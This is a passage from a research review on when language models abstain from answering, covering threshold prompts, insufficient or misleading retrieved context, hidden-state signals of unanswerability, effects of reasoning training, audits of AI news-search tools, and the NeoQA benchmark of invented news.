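Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, replied in November with a test of four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. The models answered trivia questions without documents. With a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention when it should have raised it. The drop was 5.5 points without the added line and less than one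 point with it.

An abstention rate of 91% leaves little room to rise, but Moon found the same flat response in several other models that abstained on only about 40% to 65% of the questions. The models responded mostly to being offered a particular reply and only slightly to the stakes.

Prompt wording also had a large effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The researchers told models to abstain when their confidence fell below a stated percentage. The prompt they used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of these, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%.

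None of this refutes the argument about incentives, which is simple arithmetic. Moon's models are also far smaller than the four that responded to the threshold. But the reply shows that a rise in abstention is poor evidence that a model is estimating its chance of being correct. Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers.

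Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users seldom state a threshold. A test with a stated penalty measures whether a model can adjust its caution when told to, but in ordinary use the model must judge the stakes itself.

### A listed choice or a written reply

Moon's result matters for multiple-choice tests because a listed "I don't know" also tells the model that abstaining is acceptable and how to do it. The RealTime QA set and *NeoQA* both include such an option. *NeoQA* uses multiple choice because it needs no expensive model to judge the replies, and because an ambiguous question can't produce a reasonable answer that the answer key lacks. A program can score the replies exactly and compute the Brier score from the probabilities of the choices.

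Guessing makes the results harder to interpret, however. A model that picks at random gets 14.3% on both kinds of item in NeoQA, which has seven choices, and 20% on typical RealTime QA items, which have five. Zhou and colleagues also divided each choice's log probability by its length for Llama-2 but not for GPT-3.5, because each model did better that way, so part of the difference between the two models may come from the scoring.

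Written replies avoid these problems, but someone has to decide what counts as abstaining. In RGB, that decision changed ChatGPT's abstention rate from 24.67% to 45.00%. Joren and colleagues first look for a match with a reference answer, then pass unclear replies to a language model, which helps sort them into correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations, the three categories that penalty scoring needs.

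Moon compared a model judge with a fixed rule that looks for an abstention phrase in the first sentence. Without the line that names the reply, the rule counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the judge counted another 7.7%. For three of the four model families, the rule missed nearly all abstentions. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the judge agreed with carefully checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a simple grader that used the rule and matched answers against a list.

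The judge was clearly better there, but Moon's questions have short answers and a known key. Kalai and colleagues warn that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A reply about the news can also hedge, for instance by saying that the articles don't name the winner and then suggesting one anyway. The test builder should decide whether such a reply counts as an abstention or a wrong answer, state the rule in the judge's instructions, and check a sample of these replies by hand.

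## Why retrieved text leads models to answer

Models often answer without evidence even when the prompt gives them a way to decline. Retrieved text can make a model more likely to answer, particularly when a passage seems to contain the answer. Some models detect that information is missing but answer anyway, and training can reward them for doing so. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, so it is less clear how strongly these causes affect the best systems of late 2026.

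### More documents, fewer refusals

Joren and colleagues measured how often three large models abstained with and without retrieved documents.

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

One suggested explanation is that having any context may make a model more confident, so it answers when it should abstain. The change was large for Claude and Gemini but small for GPT-4o.

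These figures don't prove the explanation, because abstaining less is correct whenever the documents contain the answer. In Musique, a set of multi-step questions that Joren and colleagues used, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, so a model that abstained exactly when it should would decline about 55% of the questions. If the figures in the table come from a similar mix, Claude's 52% is about the right total, though not necessarily on the right questions, while Gemini's 18.6% is far too low. Oddly, Gemini declined every question when given no documents, though it must have been able to answer some of them. Perhaps the prompt discouraged answering from memory, which would explain part of the change.

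*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) cites a more direct comparison, limited to contexts that lack the answer, in which the rate of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Better documents cannot explain that rise, although questions with insufficient contexts may be harder than the rest.

However, Joren and colleagues found that the models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. They read examples to find out why, and think the models answered most of these questions from memory. Other correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that guesses has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year, or on a question about which of two bands has more members.

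Partial evidence also helped models answer correctly. One question asked what role a film's star had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model could use the list and supply the rest from memory. Some correct answers remained even after Joren and colleagues removed every question that the models could answer without documents. A few other cases were mistakes by the model that labelled the contexts or the one that graded the replies.

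A model can't have learned the answer to a question about news from after its knowledge cutoff, but it can still guess, or combine a partial report with information from its training data about the people involved. The abstention tests count such answers as failures even when they are correct.

Context can also make a model more cautious. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages. It abstained in all 147 runs. With no context and a different instruction, it answered correctly 83.7% of the time. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without context, but replied "Not enough information" after a search that had missed the answer. The effect of context therefore depends on both the instructions and what the passages contain.

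### Passages that look like answers

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* separates these effects by testing the same questions with different passages. The models were Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Each prompt contained five passages:

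- In the supportive condition, all five places held a passage with the answer, with repeats where a question had only one or two such passages.
- In the degraded condition, three places held a passage with the answer and two held near-miss documents.
- In the missing condition, all five were near-miss documents that the search had ranked highly.
- In the misleading condition, one passage had a false answer in place of the true one, and the other four were near-miss documents.

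For example, one original passage names Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, while the altered version names Anne Archer and reads just as smoothly. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two datasets. The rates should be high in the first two rows and zero in the last two.

| Context | No advice on abstaining | Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | Told to reason about sufficiency first |
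|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 91.7% | 79.3% | 78.5% |
| Degraded | 91.4% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Missing | about 6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Misleading | 58.2% | 41.6% | 37.8% |

The models almost never answered when all five passages were near misses, whereas ChatGPT declined at most 45% of such items in RGB. The output format probably helped the models abstain, because every reply had to contain a field with either "answer" or "abstain". Even the prompt without advice therefore offered abstaining as a choice, and Moon's experiments suggest that such an offer has a strong effect.

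Under the instruction to abstain, a single altered passage raised the answer rate from almost nothing to 41.6%, and from 0% to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of the answers given under that instruction, 63% repeated the planted name and only 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason first made little difference.

The increase was smaller on HotpotQA, possibly because a false name can break the connection between two facts and make the passage look inconsistent. On Natural Questions, nothing else in the context has to agree with the planted name.

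Some of this behavior arguably followed the instructions. The models were told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, but the altered passage contained a definite answer, which makes the context sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. The models answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents, so they also had little chance of recognizing the false answers from memory.

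News searches return true reports that don't quite answer the question more often than they return false ones. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) tested one such case, in which a passage gives only the general category of the answer. One question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia. A news article would pose the same problem if it reported that "a cabinet minister" had resigned and the question was which one.

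Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The wrong diseases were mostly closely related to the right one. Some passages named the exact disease, some named only its category, and others discussed the drug without mentioning either. The table shows the results for passages that did not name the exact disease, where a cautious reader would decline to answer.

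| Model | Declined, category not mentioned | Declined, category mentioned | Share of answers correct, category mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.8% | 55.3% | 59.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.0% | 18.1% | 45.5% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

The two kinds of passage went with different questions, which might have differed in difficulty. Rayeed and colleagues therefore also asked every question without a passage and calculated how much the passage changed the rate of declining. Averaged over the three models, passages that mentioned neither the disease nor its category raised the rate by 28.5 percentage points. Passages with the category raised it by only 14.7. The difference is

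14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 points

with a 95% interval from −20.3 to −7.5. Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no difference on this measure, because it had already declined the two groups of questions at different rates without any passage. The pooled effect therefore comes mainly from OLMo and Granite.

The models declined more often when given an uninformative passage than when given no passage. This also bears on Joren and colleagues' explanation, since text alone did not make the models overconfident and a hint of the answer had more effect.

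The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Rayeed and colleagues. For 130 questions, they took passages that named the exact disease and either replaced the name with the disease's category or deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models declined to answer 17.4 points less often when the passage gave the category than when those sentences were deleted. In the same experiment on questions about animals and plants, such as what a species eats, the difference was 27.7 points. All three models, including Qwen, showed the effect in the medical version.

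The models were right at least twice as often as random guessing, which would be right 20% of the time with five diseases on the list. Under Chow's rule, answering at 50% confidence could be justified if mistakes did little harm, but the models were often far more than 50% confident. When a passage stated only that the antibiotic moxifloxacin treats pneumonia, all five models in the wider study picked a specific bacterial pneumonia, with confidence as high as 1.00. The expected answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia.

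The multiple-choice format makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Rayeed and colleagues also asked 120 questions without answer choices. No model gave the exact disease after reading a passage that named only its category, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of the replies gave the category. A reply such as "It treats pneumonia" is useful and honest, but it doesn't fit a grading scheme that accepts only the exact disease or an abstention.

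### Noticing a gap without acting on it

When the retrieved text does not contain the answer, a model might still give one because it failed to detect that the evidence was missing, or it might have computed a signal that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions and then not used it. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) looked for such a signal in language models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text.

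They used three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters and three datasets. For unanswerable items from Natural Questions, they chose a paragraph from the same article as the correct one. It was the closest in meaning to the question of the paragraphs that nobody had marked as containing the answer.

The researchers recorded the hidden state h at the last layer, at the point where the model produces the first token of its reply. They then trained a simple classifier on 800 examples:

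P(unanswerable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The classifier can only add up the numbers in h using those fixed weights, so it can succeed only if h already contains the information in a simple form.

The table gives F1 scores for Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of items flagged as unanswerable that really are) and recall (the share of unanswerable items that are flagged). The last column is calculated from the number of items of each kind in the test sets.

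| Dataset | Model's replies, plain prompt | Model's replies, prompt that mentions unanswerable questions | Classifier on hidden states, plain prompt | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the model almost never declined to answer a question from Natural Questions or MuSiQue, although the classifier could identify the unanswerable ones from the model's hidden states. When the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable, the model's own replies identified such questions about as well as the classifier did. The Natural Questions result is weaker evidence than the results for the other two datasets, because more than two thirds of its test items were unanswerable and a program that always abstained would score 81.6.

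A classifier may be able to extract information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, Slobodkin and colleagues altered the hidden states of Flan-UL2, another Google model, so that no classifier of this simple kind could separate the two groups. The model's F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The change also did some general damage, lowering the exact-match score on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, but it affected abstaining more.

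One worry is that a classifier learns quirks of its training dataset. When Slobodkin and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the scores dropped, though they stayed well above those of a classifier that saw only the model's input layer. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a more robust method. They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable items and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

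v = mean(h, unanswerable) − mean(h, answerable)

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states. An item counts as unanswerable if its hidden state lies far enough along that direction. Each layer and position gives a different direction, and Lavi and colleagues kept the one that, when added to the model's hidden states, most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable".

On the dataset that supplied the training examples, the direction caught slightly fewer unanswerable items than a trained classifier. But on other datasets, the classifier's performance fell by 30.2% on average, while the direction's fell by 7.4%. The models were Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. One of the four datasets, RepliQA, consists of documents that people wrote for the test and that are not on the web, so the models couldn't know the answers from training.

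Adding enough of the direction made a model abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed the model to answer even when the passage was insufficient. This supports a causal role for the direction, but Lavi and colleagues had chosen it for its effect on abstaining, so some effect was expected.

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test across datasets in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, using six newer open models, including Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Classifiers trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored a random unanswerable item higher than a random answerable one 77% to 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

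Their version of MuSiQue prevents models from recognizing unanswerable questions by their wording. Every question appears once with a sufficient context and once with a context in which a similar but unhelpful paragraph replaces a necessary one. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 0.48. The same classifier scored 0.94 on two collections of questions that nobody can answer, which confirms that such questions are recognizable from their wording.

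However, the signal does not reliably indicate every kind of missing information. Classifiers trained on passages with missing facts sometimes worked on maths problems with missing numbers and sometimes did worse than chance, depending on the model and the layer. Kamiński and colleagues also found that using the signal to decide when to abstain worked less well than a one-line prompt instruction.

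Reasoning models allow a more direct check because they write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and a reader can see whether those steps mention a problem. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on questions that lacked a necessary fact. A language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned that the fact was missing and whether the final answer was an abstention.

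| Model | Reasoning mentioned the gap | Final answer abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |

When the models mentioned that something was missing, they still gave a definite answer about 60% of the time. In roughly half of all cases they didn't mention it, so failing to notice is also a large part of the problem. The questions were mostly about maths, science and medicine, without retrieved documents. The proportions could be quite different for a model that reads five news articles, because it has more to overlook.

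### What training rewards

Kirichenko and colleagues used AbstentionBench to find out which kinds of training make models more or less likely to abstain. They tested 20 models on its more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The datasets include medical cases, moral dilemmas, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. The researchers made three others by taking maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

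The part closest to news uses questions from FreshQA. A question counts as unanswerable if its correct answer has changed since the latest knowledge cutoff among the tested models. The models receive no documents, so they have to realize that a remembered answer may be out of date. On these questions, models with more correct answers overall tended to abstain less. This is plausible, since a model that remembers more old facts has more outdated answers to give.

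Making a model larger had almost no effect on abstaining. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters performed about equally well.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training lowered the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the training improved accuracy. Like Gu and colleagues, they found that the reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed level or got worse.

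Models probably answer when they should abstain because of how reasoning training rewards them. Much of this training uses problems with a known answer, and a program awards a point when the model's answer matches it. This encourages guessing in the same way as the right-or-wrong tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize. The Tülu 3 models offer some support for this explanation. Their developers released a version from each stage of training, and abstention became worse in the final stage, which used this kind of reward.

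Abstention also fell before reasoning training. For questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, the sharpest drop came when the model learned to imitate example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples included few such questions. This matters for the news tests because a failed search also leaves a model with context that lacks necessary information.

A language model with 8 billion parameters identified which replies were abstentions, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to detect a drop of 24% but not small differences between models. The comparison also covers only two reasoning models, both from early 2025.

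In 2026, Gu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the reward by training their two reasoning models on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems. A model earned a point for solving a complete problem or abstaining on an incomplete one, and lost a point for abstaining on a complete one. Abstention on incomplete problems rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for the DeepSeek model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for Qwen. On complete problems, the share of correct answers fell by less than two percentage points.

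Reasoning models abstain too rarely, as Kirichenko and colleagues found, but the training method doesn't make this inevitable. It depends on whether the training problems include some that the model should decline, and on how much reward the model gets for declining them. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published fit this view. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini, although both are OpenAI reasoning models.

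### Do newer systems still fail?

Open models of moderate size still answered questions without sufficient evidence in 2026. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the items with insufficient evidence. Some also refused items with sufficient evidence, at rates of up to 29.7%.

An answer without evidence is also hard to detect after it is written. The researchers used NeoQA's invented news to test four methods that judge support by reading the finished answer. For each question, the methods had to rank a sufficient set of documents above an insufficient one. They did so 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

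*VELD-QA* (2026), which tests models on questions about charts and other visual material in long documents, gives some indirect evidence about the leading models. It compares their accuracy when given exactly the right pages with their accuracy when given the top three pages from a search. With the search results, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points of accuracy when every necessary page was included and 35 to 39 points when one was missing.

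These models evidently cope well with a little irrelevant material, but they depend heavily on the search. The scores measure only accuracy, not how often the models abstained, and a model that abstained perfectly would also lose many points when a page was missing. Older models also made mistakes when the search had found everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points in that case, usually because it cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

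### Audits of news assistants

People who ask about the news mostly use finished products whose search engines and instructions outsiders cannot see. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center tested eight of these products for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025). They chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every product an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 questions. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

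The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the questions, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, hedged in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. Seven of the eight tools were more likely to give a wrong answer than to reply that they couldn't find the article. The exception was Microsoft's Copilot, which declined more questions than it answered.

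The paid versions, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, identified more articles correctly than the free versions, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. In an earlier test of ChatGPT alone, Columbia Journalism Review similarly counted 153 partly or entirely wrong replies and only seven in which ChatGPT acknowledged that it couldn't answer accurately.

These results cover products from 2024 and early 2025, and the companies have since replaced their models. Each tool received each excerpt only once, so another attempt could have produced a different reply. Even so, an error rate above 60% on a task that ordinary search handles easily is unlikely to be due to chance.

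The audit is less informative about abstention because nobody outside the companies knew what the tools had retrieved. A wrong answer was a failure to abstain if the tool's search had missed the article, but a reading error if the article was in the context. Copilot's refusals may likewise have been sensible replies to failed searches or a case of over-abstention. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, the program that collects pages for it, so in principle Copilot could have found every article.

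Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar did have a rough substitute for labels. They expected a tool to decline questions about articles from publishers that blocked its crawler. But Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. It may have ignored the block or found the text elsewhere. ChatGPT, for example, cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article, although USA Today blocked its crawler. Kochergin and Konovalov found the same weakness in labels based on gold documents.

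Counting refusals can also mislead because products decline to answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. Gemini refused some questions because the excerpt seemed to be about politics, even when the publisher allowed its crawler. Someone who simply counted refusals would mistake these for caution about missing evidence.

An audit needs some questions for which declining is certainly correct. Auditors who can't see the retrieved pages could add excerpts from unpublished articles they wrote themselves. No search could find the source of such an excerpt, so any headline and web address a tool gave for it would be made up.

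## What happens when the news is no longer new

A news test works only if the model has not already learned the answers. This stops being true once developers train newer models on data that covers the events. For example, the quiz question from July 2022 asked about a leader's resignation, and the search returned articles about Andrew Cuomo. A model trained in 2025 will have seen many reports that Boris Johnson resigned. If it gives his name, the reply counts as a failure to abstain, even though the answer is true and the model had a good source for it. The answerable items are also less useful, because a model can get them right from memory without reading the documents.

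### How much models remember

*NeoQA* tests this on RealTime QA. The researchers gave 2,208 four-choice quiz questions, without documents, to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023. The questions date from June 2022 to September 2024, with 1,548 from RealTime QA itself and 660 from later quizzes on the Wayback Machine. The model did better on the older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, well before the stated cutoff. Even on news it could not have seen, it stayed above the 25% expected from guessing, probably because common sense rules out some choices.

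The researchers think memory explains most of the decline, but perhaps not all of it, because quizzes from different months may differ in difficulty. They suspect the drop came early because developers state cutoffs conservatively and data from different sources ends at different times.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) compares stated cutoffs with the dates models give when asked and with estimates from a test of their knowledge. Some models have more than one estimate.

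| Model | Developer's date | Model's own reply | Estimates from the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-4o-mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

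If a test uses only events after a model's stated cutoff, an estimate earlier than that date does no harm. A later estimate is a concern, and one estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is seven months later than the date OpenAI gave. A question about January 2022 would appear to postdate that model's training but might not. Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable either, since GPT-4o-mini's reply was off by at least a year.

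The news in the abstention set built from RealTime QA may no longer have been new to some models as early as 2023. The questions date from June and July 2022, and Zhou and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on them. According to the model card in *Llama 2* (2023), the pretraining data has a cutoff of September 2022 and some of the tuning data is as recent as July 2023. Llama 2 could therefore have been trained on reports of the events, and some of its failures to abstain could have been correct answers from memory.

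The effect was probably small. With the base prompt and demonstrations, Llama 2 answered only 56.5% of the answerable items correctly, even though the documents contained the answers, so it is unlikely to have memorized the quizzes well. The models that other researchers tested on the same questions in 2025, such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, are much more likely to have had the material in their training data. The summer of 2022 is before the training cutoff of any current model, so the set now mostly measures whether a model will abstain from giving an answer it learned in training.

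### Replacing the questions

The simplest response is to write new questions every week or every quarter, as several of the news collections do. This keeps the questions fresh but makes scores from different dates hard to compare. If one model scores 70% on the March questions and a newer one scores 75% on the September questions, the newer model may be better or September's news may have been easier. Testing both models on the September questions would settle that if the older model is still available, but then every update requires retesting all the earlier models.

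New questions also stay new only until models are next trained. NeoQA therefore uses invented news, so that the same questions can be used for years.

### Inventing the news

NeoQA contains 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, written by GPT-4o. One begins with a pop-up dessert restaurant, Amber Glaze Delights, in the invented city of Alveris. A food blogger, Selvia Renek, then accuses it of hiding where its ingredients come from, and the scandal leads to a debate about an ethical certification program for food businesses.

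For each event, GPT-4o wrote an outline of 20 to 30 sentences, each stating a separate fact. A program compared the names of people, places and organizations with Wikipedia, and GPT-4o replaced any that already existed. Even with new names, the model could have retold a real story, so it had to propose several continuations that could not all happen, and a program picked one at random. In one continuation that was not chosen, a restaurant suspended its operations for an internal audit.

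GPT-4o also wrote 12 news articles about each event, three in each of four styles: progressive, conservative, objective and sensational. Each article covers a known selection of sentences from the outline, and each question comes with a list of the sentences needed to answer it. A program can therefore make a question unanswerable by removing every article that covers one of those sentences, which is hard to do reliably with real news.

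There are four types of question:

- A time-span question asks how long passed between two events, such as the announcement of a public forum and the forum itself.
- A multi-step question requires a linking fact. One asks what the author of the investigative piece behind the hashtag #SourcingScandal questioned about the certification program. An article from April identifies the author as Renek, and another from July reports that she doubted whether the program was robust enough.
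- A false-premise question changes a detail so that it contradicts the articles. In the same example, it asks what the author questioned about the program's cost.
- An over-specific question adds a detail that the articles neither confirm nor deny, such as the program's ability to address exploitative labor practices.

Each question has seven choices: the correct answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". For the last two types, "unanswerable" is always correct.

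The researchers had GPT-4o answer each time-span and multi-step question again using only the sentences on that question's list, and discarded the questions it failed to answer correctly. They also discarded time-span questions that could be answered with part of the evidence missing, usually because the question itself revealed a date. These checks removed 1,122 questions, or 42.5%. An entailment model then compared the articles with the outlines. It found 98.1% of the sentences that an article was supposed to contain, and classified 92.2% of the others as absent. The researchers excluded any article for which the model contradicted or failed to confirm a label that mattered for the question.

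Three people judged each of 350 items, and their majority agreed with NeoQA's label 94% of the time. Agreement was 100% on multi-step questions but only 87% on over-specific ones. People had an easier task than the models because they saw two articles or two sentences and had fewer choices. They also read a justification for each choice, always beginning "This answer is correct because", which may have influenced them. Some over-specific questions probably do have a defensible answer, so nobody should expect a model to score 100% on them.

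### What models did with invented news

In the main experiment, models received every article published up to the date of the question, except any the researchers had removed. An answerable item came with about 83 articles on average, of which about eight were relevant. The table shows the share of correct replies for the best model, the weakest, and GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers tested on a sample of 499 items because of the cost. Phi3 mini is a small Microsoft model.

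| Item | Correct reply | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4 Turbo | Phi3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, all evidence present | The answer | 79.4% | 88% | 79.8% |
| Time-span, all evidence present | The answer | 67.3% | 84% | 21.0% |
| Multi-step, evidence removed | Unanswerable | 41.7% | 25.3% | 3.1% |
| Time-span, evidence removed | Unanswerable | 62.1% | 58% | 27.4% |
| False premise | Unanswerable | 38.6% | 15% | 0.6% |
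| Over-specific | Unanswerable | 26.7% | 15% | 1.2% |
| ADTScore | | 53.2 | 42.4 | 12.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo was the best of the three at answering, but it answered about three quarters of the multi-step questions whose evidence was missing. Phi3 mini did as well as Qwen on the answerable multi-step questions but almost never declined to answer, so its combined score is below the 14.3 expected from random choices.

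Asking the models to reason step by step raised Phi3 mini's score to 41.9, because the model declined to answer far more often, but lowered Qwen2.5 32B's to 48.2.

The models were most likely to go wrong when only the linking fact was missing. Suppose the articles that name Renek as the author of the exposé are gone, but the July article about her doubts remains. A reader can't tell whether she is the person in the question. In such cases, between 69.7% and 90.7% of the models' errors were answers that would have been correct with full evidence. The models had apparently found a sentence that fitted the second half of the question and ignored the first half. When the answer itself was missing, they declined more often, and most of their errors were wrong choices.

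When most of the models answered a question correctly with full evidence, they were more likely to answer it wrongly when the link was missing. The correlation was modest, between −0.12 and −0.37 for the models where it was significant. This would make sense if the models match the question to the sentence with the answer, which works with full evidence but fails when the other fact is removed.

Training on easier items may not correct this. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) studied fact-checking models, which classify evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient to decide. Models trained on items with shortcuts failed to classify evidence as insufficient when it was related to the claim. Training on a mixture of item types reduced the problem but did not remove it.

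In a separate experiment, the researchers added 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 irrelevant articles to the same questions. All the models did best with none. Most of the drop in performance came with the first 20, and the smallest models had the largest drops. Irrelevant articles also affected abstention. When part of the evidence was missing, Qwen2.5 14B mostly declined to answer if there were no irrelevant articles, but with 80 it often answered as if the linking fact were present.

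Because of licensing and company rules, the researchers tested only models of moderate size, apart from the GPT-4 Turbo sample, and all of the models are now old. The NeoQA results are therefore weak evidence of how often the leading systems of late 2026 would make the same mistakes.

### Guessing about a world that does not exist

A model cannot have read about Alveris, but it may still guess what happened there. When GPT-4 Turbo answered four-choice questions with no articles and no option to decline, it got 24.4% of the time-span questions right, about the 25% expected by chance, but 53.6% of the multi-step questions.

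They looked through the correct guesses and found no obvious clues. They explain this by the fact that GPT-4o wrote the whole dataset, so the true answers may be text to which a related model assigns high probability. But some questions look guessable. One is about which issue, mentioned by a clinic administrator, a health app could help with. Three of the choices are about the app's privacy, its encryption and the recruitment of privacy experts. The fourth, which is correct, is about shortages during norovirus outbreaks, the issue a clinic administrator would most naturally mention.

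This weakens NeoQA's claim to measure reading alone, because a correct answer to an answerable multi-step question may be partly a guess. It matters less for the unanswerable items, where any guess counts as an error. Models that could guess may also still decline when given the option. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave six models 402 answerable NeoQA questions without any articles and with "unanswerable" as a choice. Four models chose it every time, and a fifth did so 94% of the time.

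The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which chose "unanswerable" for only 61.4% of the 402 questions. It picked a definite answer for at most 155 and got 60 right, or about 39%. Random picks among the six definite answers would be right about 17% of the time, so Qwen2.5-7B could also guess the invented facts fairly well. It has no connection with OpenAI, which developed GPT-4o, so the clues are less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's models.

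NeoQA could also become outdated if its articles entered a model's training data, because the model could then learn the fictional world as it learns the real one. The researchers released the dataset in encrypted form to make this less likely.

### Missing evidence and overlooked evidence

A model can also fail on a multi-step question because it overlooks an article in the prompt. Zhang, Meng and Collier tested this by giving models 18 documents per question and moving the two necessary ones between the beginning, middle and end of the prompt. They used questions from NeoQA and from MuSiQue, a collection of multi-step questions based on Wikipedia. They tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

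On MuSiQue, the position of the documents had a large effect. Ministral-8B, an open French model, answered 29.7% of the questions correctly when both documents were at the beginning and 18.7% when both were in the middle. With one in each place, it answered 21.5% correctly, which is below the average of the two. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because the model fails to answer a question if it misses any one of the facts in the chain.

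They then told the models which two documents to use. On MuSiQue, this raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.5 points when the documents were at the end. They conclude that the models could often combine the facts but had failed to locate them. The hint also made the task easier by reducing 18 candidates to two, so the improvement is an upper limit on the accuracy lost by failing to locate the facts.

The conclusion fits NeoQA less well. The documents' position mattered little there, and the same hint added at most 6.4 points when both documents were in the same part of the prompt. Even when the models received only the two necessary articles, they answered 63% to 72% of the questions correctly. They must have made the remaining errors for reasons other than overlooking an article, such as miscalculating dates or misreading the question.

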